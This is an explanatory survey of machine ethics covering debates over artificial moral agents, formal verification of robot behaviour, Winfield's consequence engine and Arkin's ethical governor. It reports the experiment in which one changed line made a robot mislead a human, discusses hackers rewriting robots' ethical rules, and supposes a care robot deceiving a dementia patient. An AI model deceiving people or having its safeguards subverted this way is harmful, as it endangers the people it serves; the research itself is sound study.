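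According to Formosa and Ryan, the equivalent box for a driverless car would be a zone with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Cars would be easier to design for such zones, but everywhere else people would still depend on human drivers, whom Formosa and Ryan consider more dangerous. Accidents would also happen inside the zone, for instance if an animal got in or one car broke down in front of another. The same difficulty applies to a home robot, which is useful largely because it can move around among people.

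Rosas argues that a machine's need for moral reasoning depends on how much it knows. A robot with a narrow job can follow rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x", and only its programmers need to think about the principles behind them. But a robot that could learn facts in any domain and move about freely would understand how people get hurt, and it would be unwise to let it learn this without also learning that harm is bad. This is probably the best argument for explicit moral reasoning, though it applies to much more general machines than the care robots of 2019, which Rosas thought needed only implicit rules.

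Winfield is unconvinced that complexity makes artificial moral agents a special case, because all robots are somewhat unpredictable in an unpredictable world. Winfield would still subject these agents to tougher checks than other machines. Some people hope that moral reasoning will generalise to new situations and others fear that it won't, but argument can't settle the question because the answer depends on how particular machines behave.

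### Public trust

Vincent Wiegel wrote that building artificial moral agents would increase "our trust and confidence" in machines that act for us. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom or what the public is supposed to trust. Trusting the algorithm requires that people can examine how it works, trusting the designers requires a code of conduct, and trusting the development process requires standards and certificates like those for Fairtrade goods. None of these measures requires a robot that reasons morally. They also warn that many people accepting a technology, such as phone apps that track their location, doesn't make it morally acceptable.

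They then argue that machine ethicists contradict themselves by expecting the same machine to be both unpredictable and trustworthy. Machine ethicists say that robots need morals because they are unpredictable, and also that robots with morals will be trustworthy.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's own example of AlphaGo suggests that an unpredictable machine can still be reliable. An opponent may have no idea where it will play next and still be certain that the move will be legal. Similarly, suppose a robot has 50 acceptable responses to a situation and is equally likely to choose any of them. An observer guessing which one it will choose will be right only 2% of the time, but can be certain that the response will be acceptable. People rely on each other in much the same way. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that one might trust an unpredictable person, and Neely asks why they hold machines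 to a different standard.

The two expectations are therefore compatible, but the objection still gives some reason to demand evidence. AlphaGo's programmers could write down the rules of Go and make illegal moves impossible, but nobody has a similar list of acceptable actions in a kitchen. The complexity argument starts from situations that engineers can't foresee, which are also where they will find it hardest to show that a robot's behaviour stays within bounds. Susan and Michael Anderson hope that a principle learned from cases on which ethicists agree would "ideally" cover unanticipated situations too, and would let the robot justify what it did. That would help people check its reasons, though a robot could state a principle clearly and still misread the situation.

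Moral reasoning could reduce some kinds of trust. Formosa and Ryan compare an ordinary bomb, which explodes when dropped, with an autonomous weapon that may hold back if it detects a child. The autonomous weapon is arguably better behaved but harder to predict. Likewise, a care robot might decide that it should deceive a patient with dementia into taking medicine. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust counts neither for nor against artificial moral agents in general. Winfield doubts that trust would depend much on a robot's ethics, and would rather that an elderly person could ask "what would you do if I fell down?" and get a plain answer. Winfield also notes that without field trials nobody knows whether moral reasoning raises trust.

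### Preventing misuse

In the film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him steal again. A robot with morals might refuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that it often isn't clear what counts as misuse, and give the example of a fourth glass of wine. In another of their examples, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start. A strict rule against drink-driving would leave her in danger, but a car that weighed the consequences might let her drive, and she might then kill someone.

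Formosa and Ryan draw the opposite conclusion from this example. The car that refuses to start is a simple safety device that can't take account of the woman's danger, and they ask why that would be better than a machine that could at least try to judge the situation. But a car that judged the situation would need information about the violence. If it relied on the driver's word, any drunk driver could make the same claim. Poulsen supports moral reasoning in care robots but would never put it in a breathalyser, because a machine whose main purpose is safety shouldn't make exceptions to safety.

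Whether a robot should have moral reasoning may depend on what it is for. Neely gives the example of a long-handled grabber, which extends its user's arm to reach a high shelf. Nobody wants it to judge whether they should have the item they are reaching for. A robot that serves as a second pair of hands is similar. There is more reason for a robot to object to some requests if someone has asked it to look after their health, although patients may also refuse treatment or change their minds. Considering a robot's role seems more useful than asking whether robots in general should prevent misuse. It also means that people make much of the moral decision when they choose a robot and agree to its role.

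Putting ethical rules in a robot also creates a new way to misuse it. Winfield reports that changing less than one line of code turned an experimental ethical robot into an aggressive one.

### Better moral reasoning, and losing the skill of it

In 1994 the computer scientist James Gips suggested that a robot could live as a moral saint, though few people do, because it would never get tired, play favourites or lose its temper. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a similar case for military robots, arguing that they would not rape or pillage.

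Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that calling moral reasoning "better" requires a standard, and philosophers don't agree on one. Consistency is a virtue only if the machine is consistently right. If it stated a moral truth that no human had discovered, people would have to take it on faith. Rosas thinks this scepticism is misplaced, since few people would dismiss human rights as fiction merely because philosophers can't prove them. The Andersons would confine machines to areas where ethicists agree, which is cautious but limits them to the cases where superior moral reasoning matters least.

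Formosa and Ryan try to make a case for giving robots moral reasoning that does not depend on a theory of moral truth. A human driver who must hit either a tree or a child has time only to react by instinct, whereas a computer might have time to weigh moral considerations. They argue that it is better to weigh these before a life-and-death decision than not to. That is plausible if the considerations are good ones, but a car that reasons from a bad principle could do worse than a driver who reacts by instinct. Sison and Redín point out that their argument does not address which principles to program.

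Some critics also think moral judgement requires emotion. In *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, Danaher (2019) interprets Amanda Sharkey as arguing that moral agency depends on emotions such as empathy, shame and resentment, and that those emotions depend on a living body. Someone could accept the first claim and still doubt the second. The Andersons reject the first, because people often behave badly when they are carried away by their feelings. They would have a robot recognise emotions in others without having any itself.

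People who left moral decisions to machines might get worse at making their own, even if the machines reasoned better. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins connect it to Aristotle's view that practising moral judgement is part of living well, so handing it over would be a loss even if every decision improved. Formosa and Ryan reply that it would be perverse to refuse better decisions "just so that we can continue to make inferior moral choices ourselves". They add that people could still practise through friendships, elections and novels. Sison and Redín doubt that all these kinds of practice are equivalent.

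Poulsen compares the worry about deskilling to Socrates' complaint, in Plato, that writing would make people forgetful. Neely points out that owning a calculator doesn't stop people from doing arithmetic. These comparisons show that deskilling isn't certain, but nobody in this exchange has measured how living with such machines affects carers or patients. Herzog, in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, adds that early, crude systems could narrow the range of ethical arguments people use and reinforce social inequality.

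Some also hope that building moral machines would teach people about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of the situation all influence human morality, so programming an ethical theory won't reveal much about how people think. But research can clarify ethics without describing psychology. The Andersons say that MedEthEx, their program for advising on medical dilemmas, derived a previously unstated principle from experts' judgements. The chance of clarifying ethics is a good reason to research moral machines, but not to buy them.

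### Who answers for the robot

Several objections concern the effect on human responsibility. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller want designers to keep responsibility "tethered to humans". Joanna Bryson argues that people own robots and are therefore responsible for them, and that robots should continue to serve people and not be designed as moral agents. In *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, Amanda Sharkey (2017) examines the reasons for holding humans rather than robots responsible, and what those reasons imply about where people should deploy robots.

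Philosophers report Ryan Tonkens's argument in different ways. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say he argues that people will never agree on which ethical theory to program, so there is no point in starting. Sison and Redín quote him as arguing that if engineers built a truly virtuous machine and restricted it to particular tasks, they would violate its autonomy and so break the moral code they had designed it to follow. Formosa and Ryan answer the first argument by pointing to areas of broad agreement, such as the rules of war, and the second by noting that simple machines without consciousness have no such claim to freedom.

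Formosa and Ryan distinguish three worries about blame. People may blame the robot when they should blame its maker. They may find that nobody is fully responsible, because the maker didn't choose the particular action. Or they may want to punish the robot but have no way to. Formosa and Ryan think regulation can deal with much of this. A law could make manufacturers or owners liable, or require users to buy insurance. People already hold dog owners responsible for animals they don't fully control. Insurance pays for the damage, but it may not satisfy an injured person who wants an individual to answer for it.

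Sison and Redín offer a deeper reason for keeping responsibility with humans. For Aristotle, a voluntary action starts in the agent, who knows what they are doing and wants the end it serves. A machine gets its goal from outside and chooses only the means. They add Aristotle's distinction between action, which makes the person who does it better or worse, as giving can make someone generous, and production, which makes a separate thing, such as a chair. They class robots as products, which people can judge useful or useless but not good or evil. If a passenger climbs into the back seat of a driverless car against the maker's advice and it crashes, the passenger is responsible because they voluntarily did what led to the crash.

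*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* similarly concludes that products of engineering can't be autonomous in the way responsibility requires. Many defenders of artificial moral agents can accept all this. The Andersons don't want robots to be responsible, and say that blame should fall on the people who design and build them. Fossa thinks that Johnson, Bryson and Tonkens oppose only robots that would count as full moral agents, not tools that take moral considerations into account. The Aristotelian argument shows that "agent" is a misleading word for such tools, but not that they would be useless.

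### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on the commercialisation of robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills", which would protect the public while allowing academics to continue studying them. Herzog similarly opposes early practical use but sees no significant direct threat from research. Winfield replied in 2019 that the call for a moratorium was premature because nobody had begun to develop such machines commercially.

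Another objection is that a ban would be paternalistic, because it would stop informed adults from buying something they want on the grounds that other buyers might misunderstand it. If the problem is that companies describe safe robots as moral, a rule about advertising would deal with it and leave the robots on sale. Deskilling is a stronger reason for a ban, because accurate labels wouldn't prevent it, but that worry applies mainly to widespread use. A ban on commercial sales might also miss military robots, which governments can develop outside the market.

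### How the experts divide

The disagreement comes partly from different views of what artificial moral agents are for. Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues (2021) explored these differences among AI ethics scholars in *Perspectives about artificial moral agents*. They used Q-methodology, in which participants rank a set of statements against one another and researchers look for groups of people with similar rankings.

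Five viewpoints emerged. The first is that machine ethics is the way forward, and the second is that it is safe and sufficient to verify that machines behave ethically. The third is that machines that are uncertain about morality need human values. The fourth is that machines cannot be moral, while the fifth is that they could be morally superior to humans. The divide between safe robots and moral robots therefore leaves out some scholars' positions.

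The method can't show how common each viewpoint is, because Q-studies are designed to find distinct patterns of opinion and don't need a representative sample. It also can't show which viewpoint is correct. Participants could rank only the statements the researchers gave them.

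## What can be specified and proved about a robot's behaviour

One of the five viewpoints among AI ethics scholars was that it is safe and sufficient to verify that machines behave ethically. In formal verification, a demanding method, computer scientists write a requirement in logic and prove mathematically that a precise description of the machine satisfies it. The proof covers every situation the description allows, including those nobody has tested.

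### Checking every reachable state

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe two ways to prove that a system meets a requirement. An engineer can represent the system as a set of logical statements and deduce the requirement from them. Alternatively, the engineer can model everything the system could do and run a program called a model checker, which tests every possible execution against the requirement.

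Suppose a home robot must never move faster than 0.5 metres per second within one metre of a person. In temporal logic, which deals with statements about time, an engineer can write:

□(distance < 1 m → speed ≤ 0.5 m/s)

The box means "always" and the arrow means "if ... then". The engineer also needs a model of the robot and the person. Suppose the robot reads its distance sensor every half-second and then stops or moves at 0.5 or 1 m/s. The person can walk at up to 1.5 m/s. If the model records distances up to five metres in steps of 25 centimetres, it has 21 distances and three speeds, or 63 states. The model checker starts from the initial state and follows every move the robot's program and the person could make. It stops when it finds a state that breaks the rule or when it has visited every reachable state.

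The obvious program, which drives the robot at full speed whenever the sensor reads at least one metre, fails this check. At a reading of two metres the robot sets off at 1 m/s, the person walks towards it at 1.5 m/s, and half a second later they are 75 centimetres apart with the robot still at full speed. The model checker reports this sequence as a counterexample. The gap can shrink by at most 1.25 metres between readings, so the engineer can fix the program by making the robot slow down at any reading below 2.25 metres. The model checker then finds no bad state, which proves that the model satisfies the rule.

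The proof assumes that people walk. A child running at 3 m/s could be 25 centimetres away before the robot slowed down. The proof also assumes that the sensor is accurate and that the robot slows instantly. Some tools check the robot's program instead of a model of it, which removes one source of error, but the engineer still has to describe the people and the house.

Logicians call the speed rule a safety property, meaning that the system never reaches a bad state. If a robot violates a safety property, a finite record of its behaviour is enough to show it, and nothing the robot does later can undo the violation. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, uses the term more narrowly, to mean never entering states that could cause unacceptable harm. The logician's sense also covers rules unrelated to danger, such as "never play the radio after ten".

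"The robot eventually brings the wine" is not a safety property, because the robot might still bring it however long the person has waited. Adding a five-minute deadline makes it one. Engineers need requirements of both kinds, because a robot that never moves satisfies the speed rule but never brings the wine.

*Towards Robots for Social Engagement*, by Cucco, Fisher and colleagues, describes the formal verification of Care-O-bot, a robot that assists a person at home. The researchers modelled the robot and its surroundings in a language designed for multi-agent systems, then translated the model into the input language of an existing model checker.

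### From a speed limit to an ethical requirement

A cap of three glasses of wine a day is as easy to express as a speed limit: □(glasses served today ≤ 3). An engineer could also write □(fetch → ought to fetch) to require that the robot fetch wine only when it ought to, but a model checker can't evaluate "ought to fetch" until someone defines "ought".

The definition needs a ranking of outcomes. Suppose the robot can fetch a fourth glass of wine, refuse openly, or falsely claim that the bottle is empty. Fetching the wine may harm the person's health, refusing overrides their wish, and lying overrides their wish and deceives them. The robot should refuse if its makers rank harm to health as the most serious of these outcomes, but fetch the wine if they rank overriding a wish as the most serious.

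The robot also needs a model of what the person wants. Someone may ask it in the morning to stop them at three drinks, then ask for a fourth later. The makers have to specify which request to treat as the person's wish, and how the robot can tell whether the person is too drunk for a change of mind to count. Finally, they need a rule for conflicts, including whether several minor wrongs can outweigh a serious one.

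The engineer can then replace "ought" with a requirement that a model checker can handle: the robot never chooses a plan when a higher-ranked one is available. A correctly written program will meet this requirement whether its makers put health or wishes first, so there will be a proof both for the robot that always refuses the fourth glass and for the one that always fetches it.

In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) write that prescriptions of good behaviour are enough for people, but "for machines we need algorithms". They note that programmers can implement an abstract guideline only by restricting it to one interpretation. Mermet's *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems* similarly starts from a rule that ranks conflicting moral rules, and derives from it formal properties to prove about an agent.

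### Proofs about aircraft

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, built a ranking of this kind into the software agent that controls a simulated unmanned aircraft. The agent normally follows the Rules of the Air, as a pilot would. When it runs out of lawful plans that work, a separate planner proposes others and labels each with the ethical concerns it might breach. The agent compares plans by their most serious breach. If two plans tie, it picks the one with fewer breaches of that rank, and if they still tie, it moves down to the next rank.

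In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. Landing in a field full of people would breach a concern of rank 5. Landing in a field with power lines or on an empty public road would breach a concern of rank 4, damage to critical infrastructure. In the field with power lines the aircraft might also hit objects on the ground, a concern of rank 3, so the agent chooses the road.

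Under this rule, no number of lesser breaches can outweigh a more serious one. The agent also considers only whether a plan breaches a concern, not how badly. If a home robot worked this way and its makers ranked health above the user's wishes, it would refuse the user a sip of wine as firmly as a whole bottle.

The researchers verified a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on and might appear or disappear at any moment. They proved that whenever the agent chose a plan that breached a concern, every other untried plan breached one at least as serious. The model had 54 states, and each of the four properties took less than half a minute to check.

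The proof assumes that the designers know every phase of flight in advance, that the aircraft is in only one phase at a time, and that the planner labels the plans correctly. The researchers wrote the planners by hand for each scenario. In a later paper, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) claim only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner mistook a crowded field for an empty one, the agent could land on the crowd without contradicting the theorem.

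The ranking can be wrong too. In another scenario from the earlier paper, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and hitting a manned aircraft is the most serious concern. The printed code lists the four ranks in the opposite order to the text, presumably by mistake. An agent that applied the paper's rule to those ranks would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and it would still be possible to prove that the agent followed its ranking.

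### Proofs about a robot that rescues people

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied the same tools to a consequence engine, a simulator inside a robot that predicts and scores the outcome of each possible next action. They rewrote an existing engine so that a model checker could analyse it, and placed a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two simulated humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

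Researchers proved that the robot always reached its goal. They couldn't prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because sometimes one did. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, close to its goal, which could leave the hole between it and the second human. A probabilistic model checker calculated that the first human never fell in and that the second had about a 72% chance of falling in.

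They did prove a conditional statement: if the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that human never fell in. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because a robot can satisfy it by moving somewhere with no safe path to the human. The engine simulated only one action ahead, so it couldn't take into account that moving to the corner might prevent a later rescue.

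Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and had the model checker try every combination of four possible bad outcomes across these actions, 65,536 in all. Whenever the engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole, it predicted the same for all the other actions. This result doesn't depend on the grid's layout, but it concerns the engine's predictions, which are only as good as its simulator. The engine also treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, which the researchers consider too simple for many situations, particularly in homes, where a person's privacy may conflict with a duty to report something.

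In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues verified the ethical reasoning of a controller that they also ran on real robots. They tested it with Asimov's laws because the laws are familiar, not because they thought them adequate. They accept that in an unpredictable world "we cannot show that an agent always does the right thing", but say they can show that it acts for the right reasons. Here, "right" means only that the reasons follow the code the makers chose.

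### The house that would not evacuate

One way to choose an ethical code is to ask the people affected what they value, write it down formally, and have them approve it. Dennis and Fisher argue that this isn't enough, and describe a smart home they helped program. The home could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. Its ethical theory was the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one.

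The programmers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because the lights use electricity. They expected that in a fire at night the home would turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, for a total of +9. But people needed the lights on to see their way out. The home therefore ruled out the evacuation, because a bad consequence, worth −1, was the means to a good one.

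Each line of the program looked sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it. The system's creators couldn't agree how to resolve the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of having the lights on, so that the bad consequence is no longer a means to the evacuation.

They recommend proving both that the program correctly applies its ethical theory, as the smart home did, and that it does the right thing in particular scenarios, such as always evacuating people if there is a fire, at any time of day. Checking particular scenarios can expose a bad theory, but only where people already agree on the answer. The check is useful for fires because nearly everyone agrees about them, but there is no similar agreement about the fourth glass of wine.

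### Questions that no program can always answer

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that computers can't always make the right moral choice, even when one exists and they have all the relevant information. In their thought experiment, an engineer suspected of sabotage delivers the software for a railway switch and its source code. A robot guard should release her if the software will never send a train onto a track where people are working, and detain her otherwise.

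Their argument relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop when it runs on a given input. Suppose that a program A could always decide this correctly. A programmer could then write a program A′ that reads the text of any program and uses A to find out whether that program would stop if it read its own text. If the answer is yes, A′ runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When A′ reads its own text, it would therefore stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so A can't exist.

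Englert and colleagues show that the halting problem remains even if the engineer promises that her software always finishes quickly. For any program B and any input to it, she could write switch software that responds to a signal of n characters by running B on that input for n steps. The software sends the train to the closed track only if B has stopped by then. It always finishes quickly, but some signal will make it dangerous if and only if B eventually stops. A guard that could judge all such software could therefore solve the halting problem.

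The mathematics is correct, but it applies to a guard that must judge any possible program. A robot's makers need a proof about only one program, which they can write to be easy to check. A model checker that visits each of 63 states once is certain to finish. Englert and colleagues accept that many programs are easy to judge and that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial. They also recommend requiring producers of intelligent machines to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification.

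The guard could apply the same policy and release the engineer only if she supplies a proof, which a computer can always check in a finite time. The guard would sometimes detain an honest engineer who had no proof, but the engineer could avoid this by writing her software so that it can be checked. The policy also addresses Englert and colleagues' worry that governments might excuse the crimes of autonomous weapons as mathematically unavoidable, because that excuse fails if the makers could have built a checkable system.

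In practice, a model's size is often a greater obstacle than undecidability. Each yes-or-no fact that engineers add can double the number of states, so ten facts about a home, such as whether a door is open, could turn 63 states into 64,512. Dennis and colleagues did not settle how well their method for aircraft would scale.

### Behaviour and knowledge

The proofs about aircraft and rescues concern programs whose rules somebody wrote. Many robots also use neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. Sifakis argues that engineers lack mathematical models of these networks for proving a whole system safe. Researchers can prove narrower properties, such as that a small change to a particular input won't change the output. Otherwise, engineers must rely on tests, which can reveal a fault but can't prove that there are none. Sifakis reports that in simulation, AI driving systems that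 handle a hard case don't always handle an easier one, although testers often assume they will.

Makers can put a simple program between a robot's neural network and its motors to enforce a speed limit near people, and prove that this program works. But if the robot uses a neural network to estimate how far away people are, the proof depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

Sifakis also argues that good behaviour isn't enough to make an AI agent trustworthy. He distinguishes behavioural properties, which concern a system's inputs and outputs, from cognitive properties, which concern the knowledge and reasoning behind its decisions. If a robot says that the bottle is empty when it isn't, it may be lying or it may have failed to see the wine. Sifakis would call agent x dishonest in this case if:

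says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

This means x asserts p while its stored knowledge represents p as false. He similarly expresses knowingly breaking a rule as does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a)). An agent can "know" something false in this sense, because "know" refers only to what it has stored.

The software agents in the aircraft work store their beliefs explicitly, so a model checker can examine them. Sifakis proposes that other autonomous systems should also have an explicit store of knowledge, but he considers the rigorous specification and assessment of cognitive properties an open problem. Even if people can read the store, the agent may not follow the rules in it.

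Cognitive properties such as knowledge and understanding matter more for some requirements than for others. If engineers could prove that a robot always keeps to the speed limit near people, the robot's understanding of the reason for the limit wouldn't make anyone safer. Honesty does depend on knowledge, because its definition refers to what the speaker knows. Knowledge also matters when engineers have seen only a sample of a robot's behaviour and need to predict the rest. In Sifakis's example of a driving test, examiners assume that a person who passes understands the rules of the road and can apply them elsewhere, but a machine that passes has shown only that it can perform well under the test conditions.

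He adds that a machine hasn't shown that it recognises a prohibition if an outside mechanism prevents it from breaking the rule. A three-glass cap is such a mechanism. It would work on a robot with no information about what alcohol does to people, but the same robot might bring brandy when asked for a fourth drink.

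## Laboratory robots built to act ethically

Until 2014, Winfield thought that nobody could build a robot that chose its actions by ethical rules. He changed his mind after considering a simple good deed, stopping somebody who is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. Whoever does this may care about the stranger, but they must also predict what will happen if nobody intervenes. Roboticists already made similar predictions by routinely testing control software in a simulator, a program that models a robot and its surroundings, before running it on real hardware. Winfield's idea was to put a simulator inside the robot and keep it running while the robot worked.

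### The consequence engine

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the consequence engine as a loop. The engine starts from the current positions and headings of the robot and anyone nearby. It simulates one possible action by the robot, works out where everyone would end up, then repeats this for the next action. Once it has simulated every action, it scores the danger in each outcome, and a short piece of logic chooses the robot's action. Researchers later analysed the engine with a model checker.

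The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of events in half a second. The researchers simulated each action ten seconds ahead, which left time to test about 30 actions. Each action was to drive to one point on a six-by-five grid around a hole and the robot's goal. The engine repeated this every half-second with updated positions.

A smaller example with four actions shows how the scoring works. A robot and a human are heading for a hole. The engine scores the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The totals are added here for comparison.

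| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Total | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | 8 | The robot and the human collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls into the hole |

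If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here the human's lowest danger score is 4, for the robot moving ahead and to the right, so the robot does that and bumps into them, although it would have been perfectly safe standing still.

In a 2025 talk, Winfield described the chosen action as the one with the lowest combined score. This differs from the 2014 rule, although both give the same answer here. Suppose the robot could save the human only by driving into the hole itself, with scores of 10 for the robot and 4 for the human. The total would be 14, against 10 for standing still, so a robot that minimised the total would let the human fall. Under the 2014 rule, the robot would sacrifice itself, as Asimov's laws require, and it would do the same to reduce the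 human's danger from 1 to 0.

The researchers chose the scores as well as the rule. If they had rated a collision with a frail person at 10, all four actions would have been equally dangerous for the human, and the robot would have kept itself safe and let the person fall. So it was the researchers who decided, before the engine ran, that a bump is better than a fall.

### One person in danger, then two

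Winfield and colleagues tested the engine with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One e-puck had the engine and another played the human. The "hole" was a virtual 60-centimetre square in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The robot playing the human could avoid obstacles but had no information about the hole, and drove straight towards it.

In the first trial the ethical robot was alone, and it reached its goal without entering the hole in every run. It also succeeded in every run of the second trial. Whenever its engine predicted that the other robot would fall in, it left its route and drove close enough to trigger that robot's collision avoidance, which turned the other robot away from the hole. The ethical robot then went on to its goal.

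The conditions were favourable. A tracking system told the robot where everyone was, and the researchers had programmed in the location of the hole. The simulator ran on a laptop because the e-puck's own computer was too weak. The robot playing the human always turned away from an obstacle, whereas a person might step around the robot and carry on into the hole. The researchers had also added a term that drew the ethical robot towards anyone in danger, which they said wasn't strictly necessary but significantly improved its reaction times.

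The third trial added a second "human", also played by a robot, and both headed for the hole from the same distance. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that, in 33 runs, the ethical robot saved one of the two in 16, both in three, and neither in 14 (42%), although there was clearly time to save one. Videos showed that it "dithers": it set off towards one robot, turned towards the other, and reached neither in time. Its successes owed a lot to luck, because small differences in starting time and position sometimes made one robot appear to be in danger before the other.

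The robot dithered because it kept no record of its last decision and chose again every half-second. In their workshop slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) consider having it remember its first choice and stick to it, and call this "just as bad". That seems too harsh for this experiment, since a robot that committed to one rescue would probably have completed it, as the robot did every time in the second trial. Commitment would be a mistake if the first person stopped without the robot's help, but an engineer could deal with that by letting the robot switch only when the other person was in clearly greater danger.

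The researchers deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties because they thought it "should be determined on ethical rather than engineering grounds". Tossing a coin to choose between the two identical robots would have been fair to both and would probably have saved more of them. If a child and an adult were heading for the hole instead, people might well disagree about whether a coin toss was right.

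### One program, three characters

Winfield's next experiments used a more elaborate version of the engine in Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) describes these experiments, which were based on the shell game. In that game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and a player bets on where it is. In the robot version, two spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. One Nao played the human and walked towards a button without knowing which was correct. The other Nao, the assistant, knew.

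About once a second, the assistant's program considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing at the left or right button. It inferred which button the human was approaching from their direction of movement, and predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It assumed that the human would always follow its pointing. It then scored each outcome, for the human and for itself, with the formula

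q = 1/(1 + exp(−b(d − t)))

where d is the final distance in metres from the incorrect button, b = 10 and t = 0.25. Someone who ends up on the incorrect button has d = 0, so q = 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. Someone who ends up a metre away has q = 1/(1 + e^−7.5), or about 0.999. The curve is steep around 25 centimetres, so in practice the score mostly records whether somebody ended up on the wrong button.

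In the ethical version, the program used only the human's score and intervened whenever the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2. If the human was walking towards the incorrect button, and the correct one was at least a metre from it, doing nothing scored 0.08 and pointing to the correct button scored 0.999. The assistant therefore waved its arms towards the correct button, and the human changed course. If the human was already heading for the correct button, the assistant left them alone.

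The researchers then changed the one line that determined whose score counted:

| Version | Score used | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | It pointed out the correct button if the human was going to the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | It walked to the correct button itself, and blocked the human if they were going there too |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | It pointed to the wrong button if the human was going to the correct one, and otherwise did nothing |

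The minus sign reverses the ranking of the options. An outcome that puts the human on the wrong button now scores −0.08, which is higher than the −0.999 for the correct button. Nothing else in the program had to change, because helping people and misleading them both depend on predicting what they will do.

Vanderelst and Winfield call this result "hardly surprising" and are more concerned with what it means for real products. They describe three risks. A dishonest manufacturer could build in subtle bad behaviour to exploit vulnerable customers, and no technical measure would prevent this, because the manufacturer controls the code. Users or technicians could choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose, unless makers fix the settings permanently. The most serious risk is that hackers could alter robots' ethical rules, for example across a whole fleet of driverless cars. Makers could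 encrypt the rules, or have each robot check them with a secure server, but determined hackers might steal the keys. Vanderelst and Winfield therefore conclude that engineering can't guarantee the security of ethical robots, and that regulation and law are needed too.

They also argue that ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable" because a small number of rules control their behaviour. The experiments don't establish this, since they didn't include an attack on a robot without ethical rules. A similar change of sign could turn a driverless car against pedestrians, even if it predicts where they will walk only to avoid hitting them. Moor gives the example of a computer that sends spam because of a virus, and that computer had no ethical reasoning to corrupt. Whether a robot's safeguards depend on software may matter more, because a hacker who can reverse a score still can't make a weak motor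 stronger.

### Arkin's veto on lethal force

Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech developed the "ethical governor", a program that checks an armed robot's decisions to use lethal force. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within safe bounds. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that the ethical governor is usually considered the first working system for ethical reasoning in a machine.

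When the robot's main program proposes an attack, the governor intercepts the command. It turns the available information into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compares them with rules taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders. It blocks the attack if any rule prohibits it or if no rule requires it. Otherwise, it searches for a weapon and a release point that are likely to destroy the target with as little other damage as possible. It still blocks the attack if that damage would be too great for the target's importance.

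Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone whose main program proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because its rules protected cultural property. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because a table of acceptable damage permitted some civilian deaths for a target that important. The values in the table were hypothetical.

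In these tests the drone already knew that its targets were enemies. The team acknowledged assuming that robots could identify targets accurately in the confusion of war. That is a large assumption, because much of the difficulty in obeying the laws of war is telling soldiers from civilians. A governor that applied every rule correctly would still approve an attack on a wedding party if the robot's sensors had misidentified the guests as soldiers. Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the US Defense Department would use the design.

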